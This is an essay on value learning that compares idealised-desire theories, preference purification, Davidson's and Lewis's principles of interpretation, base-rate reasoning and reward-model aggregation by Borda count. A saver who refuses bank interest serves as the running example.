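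Peter Railton's 1986 version uses an adviser, who is the same person with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The test is what the adviser would want the actual person to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. The test doesn't use the adviser's own desires because information can remove a desire without showing that anything was wrong with it. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, imagines someone who would lose all desire to read if they already knew everything in print, which is no reason for them to stop reading now. The saver's adviser might likewise have lost the objection to interest but still want the actual saver to refuse it, because the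 saver would feel guilty about accepting it. So the adviser's choice of account doesn't show whether the principle is mistaken.

David Lewis (1989) holds that something is a value if people like us would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis requires a perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. The saver would have to imagine a life with interest and a life without it. Because Lewis's test depends on what a person wants to want, a saver who is horrified by interest but wishes the horror would go away does not value refusing interest, even if the horror never fades.

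In 1994, Michael Smith added the requirement that fully rational people agree. On his account, people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do, and all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. They would reach agreement partly by making their desires more coherent and unified. Tastes can be part of the circumstances, so one person may have reason to order wine and another to order beer. The result for the religious saver depends on whether a religious commitment counts as a circumstance, like a taste for beer, or as something fully rational people would have to agree on. If they would have to agree but never would, nobody has a reason of this kind to refuse interest or to take it.

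In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea, called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for an extremely powerful AI. The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three problems such a prediction could have: the outcome may be unpredictable ("spread"), it may contradict itself ("muddle"), or it may be so far from what people now think that nobody could easily explain it to them ("distance"). The distance is small for the confused saver, who would need only a paragraph about bank accounts to understand the result.

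Yudkowsky also wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create, which gives some protection to people with unusual principles. But his test changes far more about a person than Harsanyi's or Lewis's does. A saver who objects to interest and wishes to be more devout would become more devout in the extrapolation, but growing up further together with people who collect interest might weaken the objection. The four conditions don't determine which influence would be stronger.

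### Whether one mind could compare the lives

Several of these tests need a judge who knows what the person's possible lives would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. In one of his examples, someone choosing between several possible first kisses would need to know what each would be like, but after experiencing one, they could no longer experience the others as first kisses.

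The judge could forget each experience before having the next and recover all the memories at the end. But the judge would then remember a dozen first kisses, each of which mattered partly because it was the only one in that life. The judge might not be able to compare them, and even if they could, the comparison might be a poor guide for someone who has only one life.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, calls the fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and describes two arguments Rosati makes against the idea. Rosati first argues that what is good for people must connect with what they care about, and an adviser who has absorbed every possible life may have become so different from the person that the person has no reason to care what the adviser thinks. Rosati also doubts that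 a single point of view could take in all those lives, because what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. The religious saver's life may make full sense only to a believer, and a banker's only to a nonbeliever, in which case no single judge could fully appreciate both.

An assistant can avoid some of this by comparing only a life with one kind of account and a life with another, rather than every life the saver might lead. This is easy for the confused saver, because the accounts differ only in how much money they produce. It is harder for the religious saver, because giving up the principle might mean giving up much else, including friends who share it. In 2009 Sobel himself defended idealisation against a different objection. He still thought the problem of the first kiss was serious, but he considered informed-desire accounts of well-being the most plausible on offer.

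The order in which people learn things also affects what they end up wanting. A saver who first hears from a family ruined by debt may be suspicious of a later lecture on how lending pays for houses. If the lecture comes first, the family may seem like a sad exception. Ten pieces of information can come in 3,628,800 orders, and describing the ideal conditions as "full information" leaves the order unspecified. Sobel describes how a careful tester would find out which ice cream someone likes best by cleansing the palate between flavours and varying their order. This works because the taste of pistachio soon fades, whereas the effects of a religious conversion may not fade at all.

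A designer could respond by calling a principle mistaken only if the person would drop it whatever order they did the reading in. The belief that interest is a charge would probably count as mistaken, since the bank's terms are equally clear whenever the person reads them. Many moral principles would survive some orders but not others, and for those the learner would have to report that the test is inconclusive.

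### Why idealise at all

Suppose a perfect adviser were possible. In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) asks why anyone who believes that people's desires determine what is good for them should consult the adviser's desires instead of the person's own. He compares idealising to looking after a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving the conditions in which people form desires makes sense if there is an independent truth about what is good for them that their desires might miss. But on the view that their desires determine what is good for them, there is no such truth.

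Defenders of these theories could reply that idealised desires give more plausible answers than actual ones. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and an account based on actual desires implies that the marriage would be good for her. Enoch grants that idealising helps with such cases, but he thinks a theory needs a better justification than giving the answers people already wanted.

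Sobel answers that there is an independent truth to get right, but it is about the option, not its value. If someone wants a thing because they have a false picture of it, in a sense they want the thing in the picture. Accurate information ensures that the desire is for the thing itself. For the same reason, the ice-cream tester cleanses people's palates so that they taste what is in the spoon, and can do so without knowing which flavour people ought to prefer. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory to give familiar answers would be unlikely to choose one based on a highly idealised person, because it is hard to know what such a person would want.

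Enoch also argued that the motivations for these theories support using people's actual desires rather than idealised ones. Railton, for example, wanted an account on which people's good would not be alien to them. Sobel replies that people don't feel alienated by a restaurant recommendation just because they didn't already want to eat there. Enoch didn't accept this defence and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked the different roles that idealisation can play. He argues that subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

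Sobel's answer seems right for options that a person could sample, and it gives an assistant a good reason to explain interest to the confused saver. But it justifies fewer conditions than many of the theories include. Knowing what an option is like doesn't require being calmer or kinder, or having grown up further with other people. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's 1994 paper, leaves open how relevant Enoch's objection is to coherent extrapolated volition. Defenders of Yudkowsky's proposal could do without the claim that extrapolated wishes make things good, and treat those wishes as the best guide available. But they would then need a reason to think that these particular conditions make people's wishes a better guide.

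The religious saver also differs from someone choosing an ice cream, because the saver's objection depends on whether God forbids interest, not on how earning it would feel. A fully informed saver would know whether God forbids it, but the designer of a value learner doesn't. A devout designer and an atheist designer could build the same test and predict different results. The devout designer would expect the saver to keep the principle, and the atheist would expect the saver to drop it.

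### Joe in the cafeteria

Economists have a similar dispute about what they call preference purification. When people choose inconsistently, many behavioural economists try to work out what they would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and use that to measure their welfare. In an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein recommend the display that makes customers better off, as judged by the customers themselves. They describe a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

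Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, ask whether those improvements would determine a choice. They imagine a customer, Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what cake will do to his arteries and how much he will enjoy it. Infante and colleagues see no reason why the display couldn't still sway him.

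Suppose Joe scores the cake 8 for pleasure and 3 for health, and the fruit 4 for pleasure and 7 for health. If he weights pleasure by w and health by 1 − w, the cake is worth 3 + 5w and the fruit 7 − 3w, so he prefers the cake whenever w is above one half.

| Display | Weight on pleasure | Cake | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake at the front | 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Fruit at the front | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

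SuperReasoner knows all four scores, but they don't determine what w should be. If nothing else does either, he makes no error of reasoning by letting the display settle his choice. He could pick an arbitrary w and keep to it to stay consistent, but that would reveal little about Joe, who has never chosen one.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In an experiment they cite, people who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while people choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake. They accept that some cases are clear. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, customers who pay more than they need to have made a mistake, because the options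 can be ranked by price without relying on anyone's judgement. The confused saver is much like these customers, but a saver torn between a scruple and a child's education is more like Joe.

They don't object to a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey, and may make them consistent so that a decision model can use them. That is reasonable if the doctor doesn't claim that the patient had these consistent preferences all along. A value learner that fits a reward function to someone's behaviour could likewise avoid claiming that the function describes preferences the person already had, but it would then have no grounds for treating choices that don't fit the function as mistakes.

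### Hausman's comment and the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, observers can infer that his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. They can then say that he would prefer fruit if he weren't making a mistake.

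The rejoinder *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds detail to the story. Joe also cares about small pleasures, and thinks that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In front of the mirror, he thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake. But if he had brought only enough money for fruit and been hungry in the cafeteria, he might have regretted bringing so little. If asked which situation shows his true self, he might answer differently in front of the mirror than in the cafeteria.

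A good objection to relying on regret is that it can change with a person's mood. A religious saver may regret accepting interest when at evening prayers, and regret refusing it when the rent is due. An assistant that gives more weight to the regret at prayers favors one of the saver's moods over another. Hausman's inference is more convincing if Joe regrets the cake in nearly every setting, including the cafeteria, and an assistant could check this.

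A later defence of purification relies on structural rationality, which concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together, however the person came to have them. On this view, Joe's purified preferences are those of a possible Joe whose attitudes fit together and are otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's. If Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit, but intends to choose cake, his attitudes clash. Replacing the intention to choose cake removes the clash, whether or not Joe has an inner agent.

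Joe could also remove the clash by giving up his intention to stay healthy. That is also a single change, so closeness to the actual Joe may not determine which version of him to consult. The defence suggests breaking ties with widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as the belief that health usually is. It can use these beliefs because it treats purified preferences as evidence of what is good for Joe, not as what makes it good. If Joe's attitudes already fit together and he still prefers cake, his preference normally outweighs the general belief about health.

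This works well for the religious saver whose attitudes are all consistent, because there is nothing to purify. It works less well for the saver with shares in a payday lender, who could restore consistency either by selling them or by dropping the principle. If the tiebreaker is the widely shared belief that money is good for people, it will favour dropping the principle. A single lapse could therefore make a person lose an unusual principle but not a common one.

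Thoma offers a way to avoid choosing between the two Joes. She argues that if purified preferences are supposed to be real mental states, it is hard to believe that everybody has them, and if they are only what people would want in other circumstances, it is unclear why they should represent what people want now. She starts instead from people's desires about the features of their options, such as taste, health and cost. A choice can be mistaken if it serves those desires badly, for instance because the person has misunderstood the options. But if the desires are too vague to rank two options, and people choose differently in different settings without misunderstanding anything, Thoma would accept that neither option is better for them. A value learner that followed her approach would record Joe's preference between cake and fruit as indeterminate.

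### Predicting a reflection that never happens

Nobody has ever had full information, so there is no record of what a person wanted after getting it. A value learner can observe only small improvements, such as a saver reading an explanation or sleeping on a decision, and has to extrapolate from them. Its errors may grow as it does so. If reflection takes twenty steps and the learner has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each one correctly given the steps before, its chance of predicting all twenty is about 36 per cent. Experiments like those in which people reconsidered their lottery choices could test its predictions for the first step or two, but not for the twentieth.

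Even a learner that could predict every step of a person's reflection would need someone to tell it which conditions count as ideal. That choice is a normative assumption, and it can determine the result before the learner has any data.

| Conditions | The confused saver | The religious saver | Coherent eccentrics, such as Caligula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's attitudes are coherent | Not mistaken: refusing follows from the belief that interest is a charge | Not mistaken | Not mistaken |
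| Coherent, and with true beliefs about the world | Mistaken | Depends on whether the religion is true | Not mistaken |
| Coherent, well informed, and sensible about what is worth wanting | Mistaken | Depends on what the designer thinks is sensible | Mistaken |

A test that requires only coherence accepts most unusual principles, but it also accepts the confused saver's refusal of interest, which is consistent with the saver's false belief. Requiring true beliefs as well corrects this. Requiring good sense too gives the verdict on Caligula that most people want, but only because the designer has already decided that no sensible person would want what Caligula wants. If the designer also thinks that no sensible person turns down free money, the learner will predict that the religious saver would take interest after ideal reflection, and so attribute the designer's opinion to the saver.

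The true-beliefs row seems the best starting point for an assistant, provided the assistant treats disputed religious and moral claims as open. It can then call the confused saver mistaken and leave the religious saver alone. The drawback is that it will also find no mistake in Caligula's principle.

### Reflection with an AI's help

Researchers can help people think and ask what they endorse, rather than predict what they would think. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried this in 2024 with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A language model interviewed participants about how a chatbot should answer divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion, and helped them put into words the values behind their answers. Participants then considered pairs of values and judged whether a person who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. The researchers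 combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which arrows point towards the values participants thought wiser.

About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly even though the researchers hadn't decided in advance who was an expert.

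These figures are encouraging, but they measure satisfaction with the process, and people might be just as satisfied with an interviewer that had gently steered them towards its own view. Slovic and Tversky's participants heard arguments on both sides, and later experiments of that kind found that arguments for and against the same axiom could each persuade people. A similar check here would assign comparable groups to interviewers with opposite leanings, then ask everyone again a month later. If religious savers ended up with the same view of interest whichever interviewer they had met, their agreement would be much better evidence of what they would want on reflection.

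## Judging one person by what is known of others

Interviewers can steer a saver without meaning to, because they fill the gaps in what the saver tells them with what they know about people in general. Anyone who interprets someone else fills gaps in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann suspected that shared assumptions of this kind let people infer one another's values even though behaviour alone can't reveal them. Philosophers tried to spell out some of these assumptions in the 1970s, and Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to make them.

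### Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker whose language and beliefs were both unknown. If the interpreter knew either the speaker's beliefs or the meanings of the sentences the speaker accepts, they could work out the other. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, concludes that the only way to begin without knowing either is to adopt the principle of charity, which is to assume that the speaker is right about most things, as the interpreter sees them.

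In Donald Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands, so your companion may have misjudged the boat. But if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you and has made no mistake about the boat.

The saver who calls interest a charge may deserve the same charitable reading. Interest on an overdraft is a charge, so if the saver has only ever had an overdraft, "I don't want to pay interest" is a sensible thing to say. The only error is then about what "interest" means on a savings form, which is a smaller mistake than an uncharitable interpreter would find.

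Davidson thinks charity is a requirement for interpreting people, not a kindness to them, because a false belief needs many true ones around it. Someone who is wrong about a disease must still know enough about diseases for the belief to be about one. An interpreter who found a speaker wrong about nearly everything would have no reason to think the interpretation was correct. So if we want to understand other people at all, "we must count them right in most matters."

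Davidson later extended the argument to values. *Expressing Evaluations* holds that an interpreter has to match the other person's values with their own, but only enough to make sense of the differences. In *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, he adds that disagreement about a general principle is usually harder to understand than disagreement about a particular act. This puts anyone with an unusual principle at a disadvantage. An interpreter can easily accept that a saver didn't want interest on one occasion, but will be slower to accept that the saver objects to interest on principle.

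The argument is convincing about a person's outlook as a whole, but it shows much less about any single point. The religious saver agrees with the banker that money buys food, that banks can fail, that people should keep their promises, and on thousands of other points. An interpreter who grants all this has been as charitable as Davidson requires, and can accept the saver's objection to interest as a real difference in values. Davidson says that when others think differently from us, no general principle can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts. A designer would be wrong to apply the presumption of agreement separately to every principle a user holds.

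### Lewis's Karl and Grandy's principle of humanity

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. He lists six principles that constrain the answer. Among them, the Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and the Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis admits that "ought" here means ought in our opinion, but replies that it would be no better to go by an opinion we don't hold.

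The crude form of charity gives Karl the interpreter's own beliefs and desires. Lewis prefers a form that allows for Karl's history:

- There is a single way of learning from evidence that would lead to the interpreter's beliefs from the interpreter's evidence, and to Karl's beliefs from Karl's evidence.
- There is a single set of basic values that would lead to the interpreter's desires from the interpreter's beliefs, and to Karl's desires from Karl's beliefs.

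Both hold only approximately, because upbringing can also affect people's reasoning and basic values. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

These principles would exclude several of the accounts of the saver that Theorem 1 allows. The Rationalization Principle excludes the account in which the saver wants to be poor but works against that aim. It allows the account in which the saver values doing exactly what they do and nothing else, but charity excludes that one because no interpreter has such values. Lewis was confident that such constraints would leave little room for rival interpretations. If someone proved that two quite different interpretations could perfectly satisfy all the known constraints, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the constraints yet.

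In *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity, under which interpreters choose the reading that connects a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings in much the way the interpreter's own are connected. According to a guide from Lander University, this principle is meant to maximise intelligibility, whereas charity is meant to maximise truth. Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter shouldn't credit the confused saver with a true belief about interest if the bank's form would have misled anyone. Lewis's preferred form of charity allows for such mistakes in much the same way.

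Both versions lead the interpreter to explain unusual desires by unusual beliefs, and unusual beliefs by unusual evidence. This works well for the confused saver, who wants money like everyone else but has read a bad form. The interpreter concludes that the religious saver has the ordinary wish to do right and learned as a child that God forbids interest. That is much better than treating every refusal as a slip, but an interpreter who doesn't share the religion will consider the belief false and see the refusal as an understandable error. For the saver who thinks interest wrong in itself, there is no unusual belief to find, so the interpreter can only attribute the difference to upbringing or keep looking for a belief that isn't there.

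LibreTexts' *Morality Here and There* describes a case in which people look incompetent to observers who assume they share the observers' aim. In a Sherpa dispute, the accused man is flogged before his trial, and then his accuser is flogged. Three throws of the dice establish the man's innocence, the accuser gives him a token gift, and everyone goes away satisfied. Nobody there wants to find out exactly what happened, but observers who assume that a trial is meant to discover the truth will conclude that the Sherpa have false beliefs about flogging and dice. Everyone's satisfaction was a clue that the trial had a different aim, because people who had failed to get what they wanted would probably have complained.

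Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, doubts that people share enough basic values for Lewis's principle to work outside small, insulated communities. Piper cites widespread xenophobia, and argues that weakening the idea of common values until it covers everybody makes the principle pointless to state. Xenophobia seems weak evidence, since people can hate neighbours whose values are almost identical to their own. The second point is more serious for a value learner. Nearly everyone wants to provide for their family and avoid doing wrong, but an assistant can't tell from this whether a particular saver wants interest, because people differ on the values specific enough to answer that question.

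Lewis later decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl on his own. His *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain electronic state counts as having a particular number stored in register 17. Lewis says that a calculator with a defect that makes the state behave differently still has the number in the register, because that is what the state is in calculators of its kind. In the same way, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that amounts to desiring fame in most people, even if nothing he does suggests it.

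This could be a problem for unusual people. Armstrong hoped that an observer who could see inside Alice's head would learn what she wanted in the poker game. Suppose such an observer looks at a saver who refuses interest and finds the brain state that, in most people, is a desire for more money. On Lewis's view, the saver desires more money, unless the right comparison is with a narrower group in which the state plays another role. Lewis accepts that it may be unclear which group to compare a person with, and that the person's attitudes are then partly indeterminate.

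### What repeated refusals show

A learner that uses statistics can start from how common each explanation of a saver's behavior is among users, so it doesn't have to assume that the saver resembles the learner's designers.

Suppose that 1 per cent of users refuse interest on principle and the other 99 per cent want it, and that anyone acts against their own aim 5 per cent of the time. After one refusal, the odds of a slip against a principle are

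(0.99 × 0.05) : (0.01 × 0.95)

or about 5 to 1. Each further refusal is 19 times as likely from someone with the principle as from someone who wants interest, so the odds soon reverse. They favour the principle by about 3.6 to 1 after two refusals and by about 69 to 1 after three. The learner starts out strongly inclined to see a mistake, but a person with a rare principle can correct it within three choices.

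Suppose that 2 per cent of the majority think interest is a charge. They make up 1.98 per cent of all users and refuse interest 95 per cent of the time, as often as those who object on principle.

| Refusals | Odds if the only mistakes are slips | Odds if some users also misunderstand interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 to 1 for a mistake | 7.1 to 1 for a mistake |
| 2 | 3.6 to 1 for the principle | 2.2 to 1 for a mistake |
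| 3 | 69 to 1 for the principle | 2.0 to 1 for a mistake |
| 1,000 | Overwhelming for the principle | 1.98 to 1 for a mistake |

The odds in the right-hand column settle at 1.98 to 1, the number of users with the misunderstanding divided by the number with the principle. That ratio depends on other people, so the saver can't change it by refusing again.

Among 10,000 users, 100 object on principle and 198 have misunderstood. If an assistant has only the refusals as evidence, its most accurate policy is to treat everyone who keeps refusing as mistaken. It will be right about 99 per cent of its users but wrong about all 100 objectors. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably be satisfied with this policy.

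The answer also depends on which users the learner counts. In a community where 30 per cent object on principle and 2 per cent of the rest have misunderstood, someone who keeps refusing is 21 times as likely to object on principle as to have misunderstood. The same saver therefore appears confused when compared with the whole country and principled when compared with the neighbours. Data from a narrower group usually describe its members better, but there are fewer of them, and the assistant has to guess who belongs to the group. Choosing an Islamic bank, for instance, would be an unreliable sign of membership, because so many of Al Rayan's customers were not Muslim. Clinicians also have to choose a comparison group when they decide whether a belief is a symptom.

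Somebody also has to supply the 2 per cent figure, presumably by talking to some refusers and deciding which of them are mistaken. A researcher who thinks all refusals come from ignorance would build that opinion into the figure, like the bank staff who labelled every refuser as wanting interest.

Evidence that differs between the two groups can overcome the base rate. Suppose the assistant asks what interest is, and 95 per cent of objectors answer correctly but only 10 per cent of the confused savers do. A correct answer changes the odds from 1.98 to 1 in favour of a mistake to 4.8 to 1 in favour of the principle, which makes it stronger evidence than a thousand refusals. A rarer principle requires stronger evidence. If only one user in 10,000 held it, the odds would start at 200 to 1 in favour of a mistake, and the same correct answer would still leave them at 21 to 1.

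That seems unfair to the person who holds the principle, but a learner that ignored base rates would misjudge more people overall. Rarity also counts against a principle only when a more common error would produce similar behaviour. Suppose a saver accepts interest, works out the amount to the penny each year and gives it away. This is probably rarer than refusing interest, but hardly any misunderstanding would produce it, so a learner that includes this principle among its hypotheses should recognise it almost at once.

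### One reward model for many raters

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons normally treats disagreement between them as noise in one person's choices, rather than modelling each rater separately. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, the model gives the first a slightly higher score, just as it would if all the raters had the same mild preference and chose wrongly 40 per cent of the time.

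In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that the trained model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it would win against the alternatives.

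Suppose someone asks a chatbot where to keep their savings, and the developers collect comparisons of three answers:

- A recommends the account with the best interest rate.
- B asks whether the user is willing to receive interest, then recommends an account.
- C recommends only interest-free accounts.

Sixty per cent of raters are ordinary savers, who prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 per cent object to interest, and prefer B to C and C to A.

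| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average, so a reward model fitted to these comparisons gives it the highest score. The best-fitting scores make each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, even when individual predictions are wrong. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. In this case, the model predicts that only 42 per cent of raters prefer A to B, although 60 per cent do.

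A would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner in voting theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to pick such winners among the known flaws that preference training inherits from Borda count. In this example the flaw helps the minority, but only because C is on the list. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40, so whether the chatbot asks about interest depends on an answer that nobody ranks first. Even with C included, B wins only if objectors make up more than a third of the raters. If they make up 1 per cent, A's average is 99 per cent and B's is 50.5 per cent.

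Raters can also manipulate the result. If the ordinary savers pretend to prefer C to B, then B's average falls to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is well known in voting theory and also applies to training chatbots.

### Strong preferences and small groups

Borda count reflects how each rater ranks an answer among the alternatives, but not how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but could greatly harm those who need the money.

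Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the low-income users gain 20. Mentioning it then gives users an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 points. If the low-income users gained only 2 points, the average would be a loss of 0.4. The comparisons are the same in both cases, because 80 per cent of users prefer the answer without the grant and 20 per cent prefer the answer with it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons, however many it has, can always rank options correctly by their average value.

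An average also requires a common scale for different people's preferences. Harsanyi thought that observers could establish one empirically by assuming that people who behave alike in all relevant respects get the same utility from the same things. Davidson objects in *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* that we could double all of one person's utilities and still predict exactly the same choices, so behaviour provides no evidence for any particular scale. In his view, the basis for comparison is the interpreter's own central values, which the interpreter already relies on when attributing any preferences to anyone. If he is right, developers have to use some of their own values to give the low-income students their due weight. They would also need to limit that weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.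 The coherent Caligula, for example, would readily report an extremely strong preference.

If hidden context disturbs the value of every answer in the same random way, the reward model still ranks the answers by their average value. Such random disturbance reasonably describes tired or careless raters, but not people with an unusual principle, who agree with everyone else about most answers and disagree sharply about a few.

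The Borda result also assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs from a fixed list. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports an objection by Dai and Fleisig that elections have separate candidates, whereas a chatbot can give a vast range of answers and is itself changing while developers collect the data. The result is therefore a better guide to which kinds of preferences get lost than to what a particular chatbot will say.

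### Keeping disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts that a rater will prefer answer a to answer b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μᵦ) / √(σₐ² + σᵦ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ indicates that something the model can't see affects how people judge the answer. Another version learns a separate probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent raters who fall into two camps.

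The researchers tested both versions on a public dataset. Raters had judged half of its comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The models had no information about which standard applied to which comparison. The researchers measured what share of the variation in scores was explained by the answers rather than by hidden context.

| Training data | Mean and deviation | Separate probabilities |
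|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The share was lowest for the mixed data in both versions, so the method detected that the raters were applying different standards. But the level differed between versions, so a developer couldn't treat a single figure such as 0.53 as proof of hidden disagreement.

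The researchers also used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The version that gave separate probabilities to a range of scores did worse, at 32.1 per cent, when they used its average score. When they judged each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, the rate fell to 13.4 per cent. With this method, the model recognised the helpful answer to harmless prompts 66.2 per cent of the time, against 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. The improvement came from being cautious about disputed answers, which the range of scores made possible.

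An even split between two standards is much easier to detect than a small minority. If 1 per cent of raters score an answer at −2 and the rest at 2, the variance is about 4 per cent of what an even split would produce. A developer would have to look at individual answers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend, because the objectors would barely affect a summary of the whole dataset.

Once the developer finds the dissenting raters, the method doesn't show whether they are right. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately define hidden context to include both differences in values and irrationality. Suppose the savers from the base-rate example rate an answer that recommends an interest account. Those who object on principle and those who mistake interest for a charge both score it at −2, and together they make up 2.98 per cent of raters. A model that scores each answer by the 1st percentile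 of its ratings will give this one −2 and stop recommending interest to anybody, whatever the reason for the objections. If only half of 1 per cent of raters gave the low score, the same rule would ignore them, again regardless of why they objected.

Developers could better distinguish minorities by fitting a separate reward function to each group of raters, or to each user. This would help the religious saver, whose assistant would no longer have to follow the majority. But the confused saver's personal reward function would also preserve a dislike of interest. If the developers grouped raters by their answers, the two savers would end up in the same group.

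## When an unusual view is treated as a symptom

A learner that groups the confused saver with the religious saver still treats their refusals as evidence of what they want or believe. It could instead conclude that a saver is ill. This would pathologise the saver's view, which means explaining it by a defect in the person and no longer considering it on its merits. Sometimes this is right, because a few people avoid banks due to a psychotic illness, and debating banking with them would not address the cause. But a wrong diagnosis is hard to undo, because anything the person says in defence of the view can look like another symptom.

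### Homosexuality and sluggish schizophrenia

The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second, in 1968, classed it as a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, points out that psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions from people who came to them for treatment, and that some theories relied on studies of prisoners. People who seek out a psychiatrist are usually troubled, so the gay men psychiatrists met usually were too. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients. She found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men than among the heterosexual men.

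Hooker's data could refute the claim that all gay men were severely disturbed, but they couldn't show whether homosexuality was itself a disorder, because that depends on what counts as one. Robert Spitzer, who led a subcommittee on the question, reviewed the other diagnoses and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or impaired people's social functioning in general. Homosexuality did not, and in December 1973 the Association's trustees voted to remove it from the list of disorders. Psychoanalysts who objected petitioned for a referendum, in which 58 per cent of 10,000 voting members upheld the decision. Drescher thinks gay activism was the most important cause of the change. Psychiatrists had mostly ignored the research until activists disrupted their annual meetings in 1970 and 1971.

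Distress is an imperfect test because it can come from how other people treat a trait. After 1973 the manual still had a diagnosis for people whose homosexuality distressed them and who wanted to change, and a version of it remained until 1987. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. A saver who refuses interest may also be miserable because their family mocks them for it, but that doesn't make the principle a symptom.

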